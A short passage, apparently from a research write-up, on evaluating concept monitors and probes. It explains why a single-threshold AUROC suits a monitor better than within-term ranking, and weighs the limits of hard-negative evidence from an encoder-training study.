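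Suppose the right and wrong definitions score 0.9 and 0.8 for one term, and 0.5 and 0.4 for another. A search within each term puts the right definition first both times. But no single threshold accepts both right definitions and rejects both wrong ones, and the AUROC over all the pairs is only 0.75. A concept monitor applies one threshold to every input, so this AUROC is closer to its task than the ranking within each term.

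The evidence for probes is indirect because Mohr and colleagues trained the encoder itself, so the hard negatives could move the sentence vectors apart. A concept probe doesn't change the network's activations, so better negatives can only help it use differences that are already there. The improvement may also be smaller on unfamiliar text, because the same five rules generated the hard negatives for both training and testing. Each version also had only one training run.
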